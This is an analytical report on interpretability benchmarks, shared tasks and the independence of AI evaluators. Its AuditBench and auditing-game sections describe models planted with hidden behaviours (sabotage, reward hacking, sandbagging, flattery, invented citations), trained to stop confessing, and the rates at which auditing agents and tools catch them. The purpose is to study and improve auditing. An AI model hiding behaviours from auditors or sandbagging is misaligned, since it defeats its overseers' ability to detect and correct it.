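Two of the four teams, one in the circuit track and one in the variable track, came from LMU Munich and had nearly the same members, with eight people in common. In the circuit track, the organisers' tables cover five of the entered methods on 11 combinations of model and task, and 34 of the 55 cells are empty. The organisers suggest that entrants may have run out of memory, time or access to GPUs. None of the five methods has a score on the model with the planted circuit, so the competition produced no result against a known circuit.

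In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the Munich circuit entry, which averages the importance scores from three existing gradient methods and a slower pruning method. The team ran it only on the three combinations the rules required. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in their own *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, kept an existing method's scores but changed how they used them to choose a circuit. They dropped connections whose effect switched between helpful and harmful when they resampled the data, reserved a share of each circuit for helpful connections, and used an optimisation program to choose the rest.

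The table gives private-test scores for the required combinations. The baseline, EAP-IG-inputs, appears twice because the two sources give different scores for it.

| | CPR: GPT-2, names | CPR: Qwen, names | CPR: Qwen, colours | CMD: GPT-2, names | CMD: Qwen, names | CMD: Qwen, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, from the organisers | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Baseline, from Mondorf and colleagues | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
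| Munich's combined method | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' selection method | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The organisers' baseline figures match those Mondorf and colleagues list for the public test set, so the organisers may have compared private scores with public ones. The Munich method improves CPR over either baseline, although most of the gain is on GPT-2. Its average CMD score is no better than the lower baseline.

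Arad and colleagues single out the entry by Nikankin and colleagues for "especially strong CMD scores". But in their own table, the entry beat the organisers' baseline CMD figures on only three of the nine combinations it covered, tied on three and lost on three, once by a lot (0.45 against 0.14). It did better on CPR, winning on seven of the nine. Nikankin and colleagues describe the gains from their optimisation program as modest. On the public test set, the program improved CMD on four of six combinations, by at most about 5%.

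Only one team entered the variable track. It extended distributed alignment search (DAS), which RAVEL's winning method was based on, by adding non-linear steps during training. On Llama 3.1, this raised the average score for isolating a city's country from 58% to 70%, and for isolating its continent from 75% to 84%. The test set for cities has 1,000 items, so these gains are too large to be sampling noise. On arithmetic, the team submitted one method, which scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

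### Who built, ran and entered it

The names on the papers show how much the roles overlapped.

| Method | Result | MIB authors among its authors |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | Best circuit method in MIB | 2 of 3 |
| DAS | Best variable method in MIB | 1 of 5 |
| Nikankin and colleagues' selection method | Praised for its CMD | 4 of 7 |
| Munich's combined method | Highest CPR in the competition | 0 of 9 |

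Two of the four MIB authors on the selection entry, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, also organised the competition and edited the workshop volume that published the entry. Belinkov also co-invented EAP-IG-inputs, which supplied the entry's importance scores and was the baseline it had to beat. All of these names are public, and nothing suggests that the team used the private questions. But neither the organisers nor the entrants describe any barrier between the people who held those questions and the people who competed.

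Atticus Geiger, the first author of the paper on DAS, is joint first author of *MIB*. This one-person overlap matters less than the choice of metric. Like RAVEL's winner, DAS is the only competing method that trains its features on the score the track reports. *MIB* acknowledges that this makes DAS's win unsurprising. The win still supports the benchmark's broader conclusion that researchers who know which variable they want should train for it.

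Banning everyone connected with the benchmark would have removed one of the competition's four teams. A milder rule would let organisers' teams enter unranked, and have someone outside the group hold the private questions and write the comparison with the baselines.

### What the private questions settle

The private questions test whether entrants tuned their circuits to the public ones, and the Munich method's scores show no sign of overfitting. It averaged 1.76 on CPR on the public questions and 1.83 on the private ones, with the same average CMD on both. The team warns that it could not exactly reproduce the published baselines on the public set.

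Hidden questions can't address the organisers' concern about the variable track. As with HyperDAS, a very flexible method may find a variable that the model doesn't use, on new questions as well as old ones. Arad and colleagues want further checks before anyone concludes that the non-linear methods found something real. One such check would be to run a method on a model known to lack the variable, where finding it would be a false positive.

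The private set also has no effect on researchers who skip the leaderboard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses MIB to compare its own method, RelP, with results copied from the MIB paper. A common benchmark makes such comparisons easier to check, but the method's inventors are again running the test. MIB is also limited in scope, because its circuit track scores where a circuit is but not what its parts do, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out.

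The MIB leaderboard stayed open after the competition, but for 2026 BlackboxNLP announced a reproducibility challenge in place of a second round. It invites researchers to test a published interpretability result by tuning its baselines harder, removing parts of the method, or trying it on other models. The organisers welcome negative results. The challenge should produce more neutral comparisons of the kind that Buchka and colleagues found informative in biology, and it needs no hidden data. But each participant chooses which paper to examine, so the results won't give a ranking of methods.

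### Robust or lucky at mathematics

A second academic group has tried to study models closer to the ones people use. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition based on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), in which AI systems solve hard mathematics problems. Philipp Mondorf, who led the Munich entry to BlackboxNLP, now helps run a competition.

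An entrant's program receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of alteration, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The program must predict whether the model will solve most of the altered versions. Mathematicians write a short program for each problem that computes the correct answer for any permitted numbers. The organisers can then generate as many versions as they like, test the model on them, and label it "robust" or not.

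This avoids having to plant anything, so the competition can use strong models as they are. But the labels describe only a model's behavior, not the mechanism behind it. The rules allow entrants to use any signal from the model, including output probabilities, so a program could win without explaining anything about the model's inner workings. For example, it could alter the problem and check whether the model's answers become erratic. In early tests on one model, a probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 points, so the order of the two could easily change.

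The hidden test has 30 unpublished problems. The organisers plan to use at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases, minus any that a model can't solve in the first place or that have no clear label. These cases are not independent, because a problem that is easy to break for one model is probably easy to break for others. If two cases from the same problem have correlation ρ, the standard error of an accuracy of 70% is roughly

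√( (0.70 × 0.30 / 240) × (1 + 7ρ) ).

The uncertainty is 3 points if results on cases from the same problem are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). It rises to 5 points at ρ = 0.3 and 8 points at ρ = 1, when the 240 cases provide only as much information as 30 independent ones. Štefánik and colleagues plan to calculate confidence intervals by resampling individual test cases, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Resampling whole problems would fix this. The test would still cover only a handful of models, and entrants could slowly adapt to the hidden problems because the live leaderboard reports scores on them.

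The computing time the competition offers is worth far more than its prizes. A team can apply for up to 10,000 hours on H200s, powerful data-centre chips, and renting that much time would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The prize is $500 per track, and in May 2026 the organisers were still waiting for a sponsor to confirm it. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page lists that year's prizes for solving the mathematics at $2.2 million. More than 4,000 teams entered the main AIMO contest. The interpretability organisers hoped for 20 to 40 good submissions and planned to add their own baselines if fewer than three teams entered. They scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for 11 December.

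### Three decades of blind testing

Biologists have kept academic competitions going for much longer. CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures, began in 1994 and takes place every two years. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's structure, or soon will, agree to withhold it. Entrants receive only the protein's sequence and submit a predicted structure. Independent assessors judge the entries without knowing who made them. When DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin in 2020, other scientists could trust the result because DeepMind had chosen neither the proteins nor the judges.

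CASP keeps the builder, holder, scorer and entrant separate with little extra work, because biologists already work out protein structures and only have to delay publishing them. Nobody plants behaviours in AI models as a by-product of other work on a similar scale. An interpretability contest could still copy CASP's arrangement by asking several outside groups to contribute a few planted models each and leave the answers with a holder. Entrants would then face several builders' habits instead of one builder's, and no builder would know the whole answer key.

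DREAM, a series of contests in systems biology, has tackled a problem very similar to circuit discovery. In 2010 it asked entrants to work out which genes regulate which others, using data from real organisms and from simulated networks with known answers. The contest compared more than 30 methods. None was best on every dataset, but combining all their predictions worked well on every one. The Munich team's success at averaging methods also suggests that combining them helps, but there were so few entrants that the team had to run every method itself.

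Even a shared task with a long record can lose its funding. In 2025, CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health ran out before a renewal arrived, which put the contest's future in doubt. If this can happen to a contest that helped to establish Nobel-winning work, the builders of a new interpretability testbed should not assume that their first funder will keep supporting it.

### Borrowed time and shared machines

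MIB depends even more on temporary support. *MIB* lists a postdoctoral fellowship, a doctoral scholarship, grants from Open Philanthropy and the European Union, a gift from Google and several other sources, nearly all tied to particular researchers. It describes none of them as a budget for the benchmark. Aaron Mueller, its joint first author, had moved from Northeastern University to Boston University by the time of the competition. Early-career researchers move often, but a leaderboard needs somebody to fix crashes and answer emails long after its paper is out.

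The workshop has stayed fairly stable even as its members have changed jobs. Seven of the eight organisers that BlackboxNLP lists for 2026 also wrote the 2025 competition report. This continuity preserves knowledge but leaves the same few people in charge of the tests. Volunteers can run a yearly event well, but they are unlikely to train hundreds of new planted models for each round or guard a server full-time.

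Shared equipment would help with the empty cells. The National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University and funded with about $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models on central machines. Researchers use the nnsight software library to read and change the models' activations from their own computers, so a small team can study a model it couldn't run itself. David Bau, who leads the project, is also a senior author of MIB.

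A holder could also use a service like this to let entrants study a planted model's activations remotely without direct access to its weights. The holder could count requests and withdraw the model after the round, while entrants would keep the freedom they lose in a sealed run. To discourage entrants from simply prompting the model, the holder could log every request and have the assessors check how each team reached its answer.

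## Suites built by AI companies and by several labs together

AI companies have computing clusters, training pipelines, paid engineers and access to private model weights, all of which academic volunteers lack. They also have a practical reason to plant behaviours, because they need to know whether their safety checks work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A person working with an automated agent caught all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

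That is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did, and the company was testing its own audit.

### Blind teams and automated searchers

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, reward hacking, and to conceal it. Reward hacking means earning high marks in training in ways the developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four other teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. The builders and searchers were therefore different people, although one company organised the game. The game had no harmless decoy models, which Taylor and colleagues later used in their sandbagging game,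 so it couldn't measure how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model.

The builders and searchers in the sandbagging game also came partly from different organisations. Two of the four builders worked at FAR.AI and the other two at the UK institute, which also supplied all five searchers in the final round. Anthropic's one participant only advised.

People can't search the same model again once they know what was planted in it, so Anthropic replaced them with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. The team released a replication of one agent and materials for the others.

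### AuditBench

AuditBench applies the same idea to 56 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 6,000 chats, half of which showed the behaviour. A version of Anthropic's Claude without the usual refusals wrote these chats, and outsiders would struggle to get such a model. The other was to train on 40,000 invented documents describing how the model behaves.

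Many of the resulting models admitted to their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that document-trained models did so on about 51% of test prompts and chat-trained models on about 9%. The team therefore trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method. The stricter method cut the rates to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for chat-trained ones. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of suppressing confessions gives four versions of each behaviour.

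The searcher is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the planted model, sometimes with an extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens. It then submits ten guesses, and succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. The team ran it 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 times in all. Wrong guesses aren't penalized and every model has a hidden behavior, so AuditBench can't measure false alarms either.

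| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success over all models (%) |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's side of the chat, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2 |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6 |
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Petri, Anthropic's automated behaviour tester | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3 |

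Only the last of these tools uses the model's internals. On document-trained models with the milder suppression, interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter suppression, they lowered it by three to four points. These results are more believable because they are unflattering and come from a company with its own interpretability team.

The training recipe again affected how the tools ranked. Raw-text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text. On chat-trained models with strict suppression, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. These results support Sheshadri and colleagues' warning that a testbed that uses a single recipe could create false confidence in a tool.

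In AuditBench, the same team planted the behaviours, designed the agent and adjusted the tools, and 10 of the paper's 11 authors belong to Anthropic or its fellowship programme. The team adjusted the tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those 12 in the published results. The paper's main example of a sparse autoencoder helping comes from one of the 12, a model that argues against AI regulation. The agent identified that model's behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it.

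The AuditBench team shows little sign of having favoured its own tools, though. Six of Petri's eight authors also worked on AuditBench, yet Petri did worse than no tool. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this to Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly concern sabotage.

The agent may also cause a low score. Agents that could continue raw text without a helper model never tried it in two thirds of their runs. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to programming-contest formats in a model that cheats on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the behaviour. Outside entrants might reasonably want to use their own agents, and they can now try that because the team released the models, training data, agent and scoring code. However, the release also made the answers public, so AuditBench can't serve as a private test set.

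### SAEBench and an audit by one of its authors

*SAEBench* has looser company ties. Only one of its 15 authors lists Anthropic as an affiliation, and most of the others were independent or worked for small organisations. The work came out of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy provided a grant, and the cloud company Lambda provided computing. The team trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. It released the code and the autoencoders, and scoring a new autoencoder takes about two hours on a consumer graphics card.

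At least one author had helped to invent five of the seven designs. One of these five, the Matryoshka design, learns broad and narrow features together. It came first on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity. The team trained all the designs on identical data, which removes one source of unfairness, but it had also devised two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka won.

One of these metrics is spurious correlation removal. The scorer trains a classifier on biased data so that it confuses, for example, profession with gender. The scorer then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The other metric, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether switching off the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category.

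Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that researchers should use neither. Chanin is one of SAEBench's authors and published this audit 14 months after the benchmark. Part of it consisted of scoring the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With 50 features switched off, the perturbation score averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation *s* of 0.021. For two autoencoders scored once each, the smallest difference that is reliable at the 95% level is

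2.78 × √2 × *s* ≈ 3.93 × 0.021 ≈ 0.083,

which is almost as large as the score itself. Both metrics also fell as autoencoders received more training, at least when the scorer switched off 500 features. On artificial data with known features, the spurious-correlation score went down as the autoencoders got better, again when the scorer switched off many features.

The other metrics did better but still often missed small differences. Chanin trained four close variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only 7 of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants. The best was a newer test that uses 113 datasets instead of the original's five.

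Without the two discredited metrics, Matryoshka still leads on three others. One of them measures absorption, a fault in which a feature fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, who helped invent that metric, left it out of the audit because it diagnoses a single fault, so someone else should probably check it. The audit took more than a year to appear, and the insider who did it had no obligation to.

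### Handing a test to an outside body

None of these suites is the joint work of several AI companies. Anthropic's closest step to sharing control was giving Petri away. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the transfer to Meridian, a non-profit, in May. Anthropic said it wanted others to see Petri's results as neutral and credible. The UK institute already used the tool.

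Petri's transfer to Meridian Labs is only a partial precedent for interpretability testbeds, because Petri tests behaviour and has no answer key. Meridian Labs can maintain Petri's code with a few engineers, but a suite of planted models would also need money for new training runs.

AILuminate, a benchmark for chatbot safety, is an example of a test that companies have shared from the start. It was developed by MLCommons, a non-profit association whose board combines academics, small companies and large ones. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an open working group with members from Google, Meta, NVIDIA and many other organisations. The first version has 24,000 prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. Half are for practice and half are secret, and more are in reserve in case companies overfit to the secret ones.

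MLCommons hired three suppliers to write its prompts, about a third each, instead of asking the companies under test. It chose them from more than 25 candidates, six of which it invited to bid. Several language models jointly judge the answers, because a single judge might favour its own developer's systems. MLCommons keeps the judges' identities secret so that no company can build them into its product as a filter and get a perfect score. By contrast, Claude both wrote the training chats for AuditBench and was the agent that searched the trained models. A shared interpretability suite could avoid this by running several different agents.

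AILuminate is still not fully independent of the industry. One of its three chairs works at Google, one of the first companies it graded. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included. Ghosh and colleagues also accessed some systems through online services, where a developer could record the secret prompts. MLCommons' main protection is its power to permanently ban a system for breaking the rules.

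In biology, several organisations have contributed to a common suite. *Accelerating AI in biology with community-driven benchmarks*, from the research institute Biohub, describes software built with the chip designer NVIDIA, and a dataset and task from the Allen Institute. Biohub wanted to replace the custom tests that developers use to show off their own models. It first released the suite without hidden data, which it planned to add later.

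### Four labs and forty models

A shared suite could let companies build the test models without grading their own methods. Suppose four labs contribute ten planted models each, and an outside holder runs every lab's method on all forty. A lab's official score counts only the thirty models from the other labs. The holder also publishes each lab's score on its own ten models, and the gap between the two scores roughly measures the advantage a lab has on models it built.

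In the invented results below, only B's method has a real home advantage, of 20 points. A's models are easier than the others for every method, and D's are harder.

| Method from | A's models (%) | B's models (%) | C's models (%) | D's models (%) | Official score (%) | Own score minus official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 43 | +27 |
| Lab B | 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 | +20 |
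| Lab C | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Lab D | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 47 | −27 |

The simple gap makes A look worse than B, although A only contributed easy models. The holder can correct for this by checking how the other labs' methods did. The other three methods average 63.3% on A's set and 36.7% elsewhere, excluding each lab's results on its own models, which accounts for A's whole gap of about 27 points. The same methods do equally well on B's set and elsewhere, so B's 20-point gap remains. This correction assumes that an easy set is equally easy for every lab's method.

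A more serious problem is that the official scores rank D above A, even though D's method does worse than A's on all four sets, because D is the only lab that doesn't have to face D's difficult models. The rule rewards labs for contributing models that nobody can solve. To avoid this, the holder can compare two labs only on the models that neither of them built. On the twenty models from B and C, A beats D by 50% to 40%. The holder should also confirm that each planted behaviour appears, as Sheshadri and colleagues did by running every model through 50 scenarios.

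Ten models per lab are too few to accuse anyone. If methods succeed about half the time and the results are independent, the standard error of one lab's gap is

√(0.25/10 + 0.25/30) ≈ 0.18,

so a home advantage would have to exceed about 36 points to stand out. The average gap over all four labs has a standard error of about 9 points. It also needs no correction, because differences in difficulty between the sets cancel out. In the table, the average is 5 points, which is B's 20 points spread over four labs. A first round could therefore show whether labs in general have a large home advantage, but not which lab has one.

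Collusion would make the gap misleading. If B told A the answers for B's ten models and A's score on them rose from 50% to 90%, A's official score would rise from 43% to 57% and its gap would shrink from 27 points to 13, so A would look better and less biased. The holder might notice that A did unusually well on one rival's models, but that pattern would not appear if all four labs shared their answers.

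The design also can't detect an assumption that all the labs share. If all four labs planted behaviours by training on documents, raw-text continuation might find most of the behaviours and show no home advantage. AuditBench suggests that the same tool would do much worse on models trained another way. Assigning each lab a different training method would reduce this risk.

### Why a lab may keep its best models to itself

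The most realistic test model a company could contribute is a version of its own best system with a planted behavior. That model would contain nearly everything the company wants to protect, so giving its weights to rivals, or even to a small non-profit, would be a serious security risk. AuditBench's models don't pose this risk because they are all versions of models that anyone can download.

A company could instead keep the planted model on its own computers and let the holder send methods there to run. That protects the weights, but the company would control the machines used to score its competitors' methods and could study those methods. The holder would have to supervise the runs and keep the methods secret from the company. A simpler compromise is to plant behaviours in models the company has retired, which are less valuable than its current systems but more similar to them than most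 public models are.

Even the training recipe may be sensitive, because it can reveal how a company trains its models and which failures it worries about. If auditors can't find the behaviour a recipe produces, the recipe also shows how to hide a behaviour from them. The holder could delay publishing such recipes for a few rounds.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for a large company. The AuditBench agents wrote up to about 290 million tokens, which is little by industry standards. Skilled staff are scarcer, and when they build a good set of planted models, every lab that takes part benefits. A lab might therefore prefer to keep its own set for internal use and wait for others to contribute theirs.

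A rule that only contributors get an official ranking would reduce this temptation. Each lab would build ten models and get results on thirty more that it hadn't paid for. AILuminate gives companies a further incentive, because they can show customers a good safety grade. An interpretability method is rarely a product, so a high ranking would matter less commercially unless large customers or regulators began to ask for it.

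University teams would need an exemption from the contribution rule, since many can't afford to train ten large models. Because these teams wouldn't have built any of the models, the holder could run their methods on all forty and compare them with each lab's method on the thirty that lab didn't build.

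## Independent evaluators: access, money and conflicts of interest

If several labs contribute models to a suite, someone outside those labs has to hold the answers. Third-party evaluators, which assess AI systems but are neither developers nor government bodies, are obvious candidates because some already keep secret tests. SecureBio, which checks whether AI models could help with dangerous biology, has a private set of tasks that no other organisation sees. It regularly compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on its others, and it reports only summary statistics so that developers can't tune a model to particular questions. The holder of an interpretability testbed would need to take the same precautions.

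Independence is harder to establish. Most rules for evaluators concern their ties to the company whose model they assess, but in a testbed the entrants stand to gain, because their methods are scored. An entrant may be an AI company, a start-up, a university team or the evaluator itself.

### Five questions for a holder

Outsiders can check an evaluator's independence more easily by asking five separate questions. Who owns it? How much of its income comes from entrants? Does any payment depend on the results? Who controls publication? Does it sell or develop methods that the testbed would score?

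Two documents from the AI Evaluator Forum cover most of the questions about access, money and conflicts of interest. The Forum is a group of twelve evaluation organisations, which Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs. The first document is AEF-1, a standard with a checklist, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. The second, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), is an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies.

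| | AEF-1 | September 2026 letter | Equivalent for a testbed holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The assessed company must not control the evaluator; the evaluator must disclose any stake held by a competitor | AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator | No entrant owns or controls the holder |
| Share of income | The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose conflicts | No other significant business with AI companies; no limit on gifts | The holder publishes the share from each entrant and its staff |
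| Payment tied to findings | SecureBio, applying the standard, refuses funding that depends on results | No payment or reward that depends on findings | Funders commit the money before scoring starts |
| Control over publication | As SecureBio applies it, companies can have confidential information removed, but not bad results | The evaluator has full editorial control; companies get limited time to request redactions, for listed reasons | No entrant can withdraw a score after seeing it |
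| The evaluator's own methods | General duty to disclose conflicts | General duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts | The holder enters no method of its own |

The last column adapts the rules to interpretability and is not part of either document.

AEF-1 has gaps even for its original purpose. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's checklist covers evaluator staff who currently work for the assessed company or a direct competitor, but not those who recently left such a company or are negotiating for a job at one. The journal PNAS, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. One person on an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit evaluator, was in job talks with Anthropic, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks itself, but the checklist answer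 alone would not have revealed them.

A four-year rule would apply to most people qualified to run an interpretability testbed, so it would work better as a disclosure requirement than as a ban. Bak-Coleman also describes a rule from American cardiology that would suit a small field. Under it, an expert with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion of a treatment guideline but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, people who develop interpretability methods could advise on which behaviours to plant but have no say in the scoring.

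### Where Transluce's money comes from

Transluce discloses enough for outsiders to apply most of these questions to it. It is a non-profit with no shareholders, and it holds no shares in AI developers. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted gifts, and the companies themselves paid nothing. The policy allows paid evaluations if Transluce discloses them, but it had done none by November 2026.

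Donors who make unrestricted gifts have no contractual control over the results, but they can decide not to give again. If all the donors who work at Anthropic stopped giving, Transluce would lose about a third of its income. Suppose Transluce held a testbed on which a method from Anthropic's interpretability team came last. It could publish that result without contractual penalty, but doing so would embarrass those donors' colleagues. Gifts from OpenAI's employees don't offset this dependence, because Anthropic's employees gave more than five times as much. None of this is evidence that a donor has tried to influence Transluce.

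The 38% may also understate how far Transluce depends on the industry's success. The policy counts donors who worked for a developer when they gave, but leaves out former employees who still own shares and most foundations whose wealth depends on AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next large increase in funding from Coefficient Giving to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, helped to fund AxBench, MIB and SAEBench, so academic builders are similarly exposed.

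These ties are easier to manage for a testbed than for a risk assessment. An assessor has to judge how worrying the evidence is, and can soften that judgement without anyone noticing. A testbed holder runs a fixed scoring program, which a second organisation can rerun. A grant covering several rounds in advance would also stop donors from reacting to a single ranking.

Conflicts of interest over methods are more of a problem. Transluce trains models and builds tools for understanding other models, so an interpretability testbed might well be used to score its own work. Its policy already bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. If it held the testbed, it would need a similar rule for anyone who had helped invent a competing method, and it would have to stay out of the ranking altogether.

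Transluce is currently working with OpenAI under terms that a testbed holder couldn't accept from an entrant. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will disclose which requests OpenAI refused, which helps readers of a risk assessment, but disclosure would not make a ranking fair if an entrant could approve the people scoring its method.

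### Goodfire as builder, entrant or holder

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its four assessors. Apollo studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. According to OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use their company's platform to monitor and debug training. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks much like contract work.

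Goodfire's ownership already raises questions. Anthropic, a likely entrant in an interpretability testbed, invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that if Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI, another likely entrant, reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

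Even with neither company involved, Goodfire would be a poor choice of holder because its platform is the kind of product a testbed would score. Goodfire could lose customers over a low score, and its staff would have the answers. Disclosing this conflict of interest can't fix it, just as disclosing OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath solutions did not make those problems secret from OpenAI.

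Goodfire could still be a very good builder or entrant. Its researchers have practical experience of studying the insides of large models, which few people have. It could contribute planted models to a shared suite on the same terms as the labs, and its official score would exclude the models it contributed.

### How much access a holder needs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A METR team has employee-like access and publishes its own results. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company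 can't veto their conclusions. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have given it access and free use of their models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

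An earlier review had worse terms but a better outcome. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic block publication entirely, yet the company redacted nothing. They relied only on an internal report, while the later team saw much more. The two assessments covered different subjects, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that deeper access gives a company more to redact, even under a more generous contract.

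This supports a common objection to such arrangements, that researchers can't build a science on secret evidence. Other researchers can't check evidence they never see, or use it in their own work. Telling readers that something is missing, as METR did, makes the report more honest but doesn't give researchers the data.

A testbed holder can mostly avoid the problem by using public models in which builders have planted behaviours. No company then has anything to redact, and the holder can publish the models, answers and scores after each round. The holder needs private access only when a company contributes a version of its own system. The access agreement could then keep the weights and training recipe confidential, but not the scores. It should also require the holder to record exactly which version of a method it scored. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin,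 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but on a testbed an entrant could use the delay to improve its method and claim the old score was out of date.

Evaluators that depend on companies for access may also be reluctant to rank them. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, which is understandable when companies take part voluntarily. But a testbed exists to compare methods, and some of those methods will come from the same companies. Refusing payment doesn't solve this problem, because an evaluator like METR needs access most, and it might have to ask for access again from a company whose method it had ranked last.

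In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. For now, companies can still choose their evaluators. An organisation that could do its main work without any entrant's permission would be freer to publish a ranking.

Money for a testbed holder may come from the AI companies anyway. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. A small fraction of that would pay for a large testbed. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If that work includes significant business with Anthropic, the partnership would break the condition that the Forum published the same day, 18 September. Anthropic also admits in its announcement that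 independent evaluation has no settled system of funding.

### Testing the evaluators

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another criticism in its title. An evaluator with a model's full weights might run a sparse autoencoder on the model and find nothing suspicious. Unless somebody has measured how often that evaluator finds planted behaviours, nobody can tell whether the model is clean or the search was poor. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Testbeds therefore have a second use in checking evaluators.

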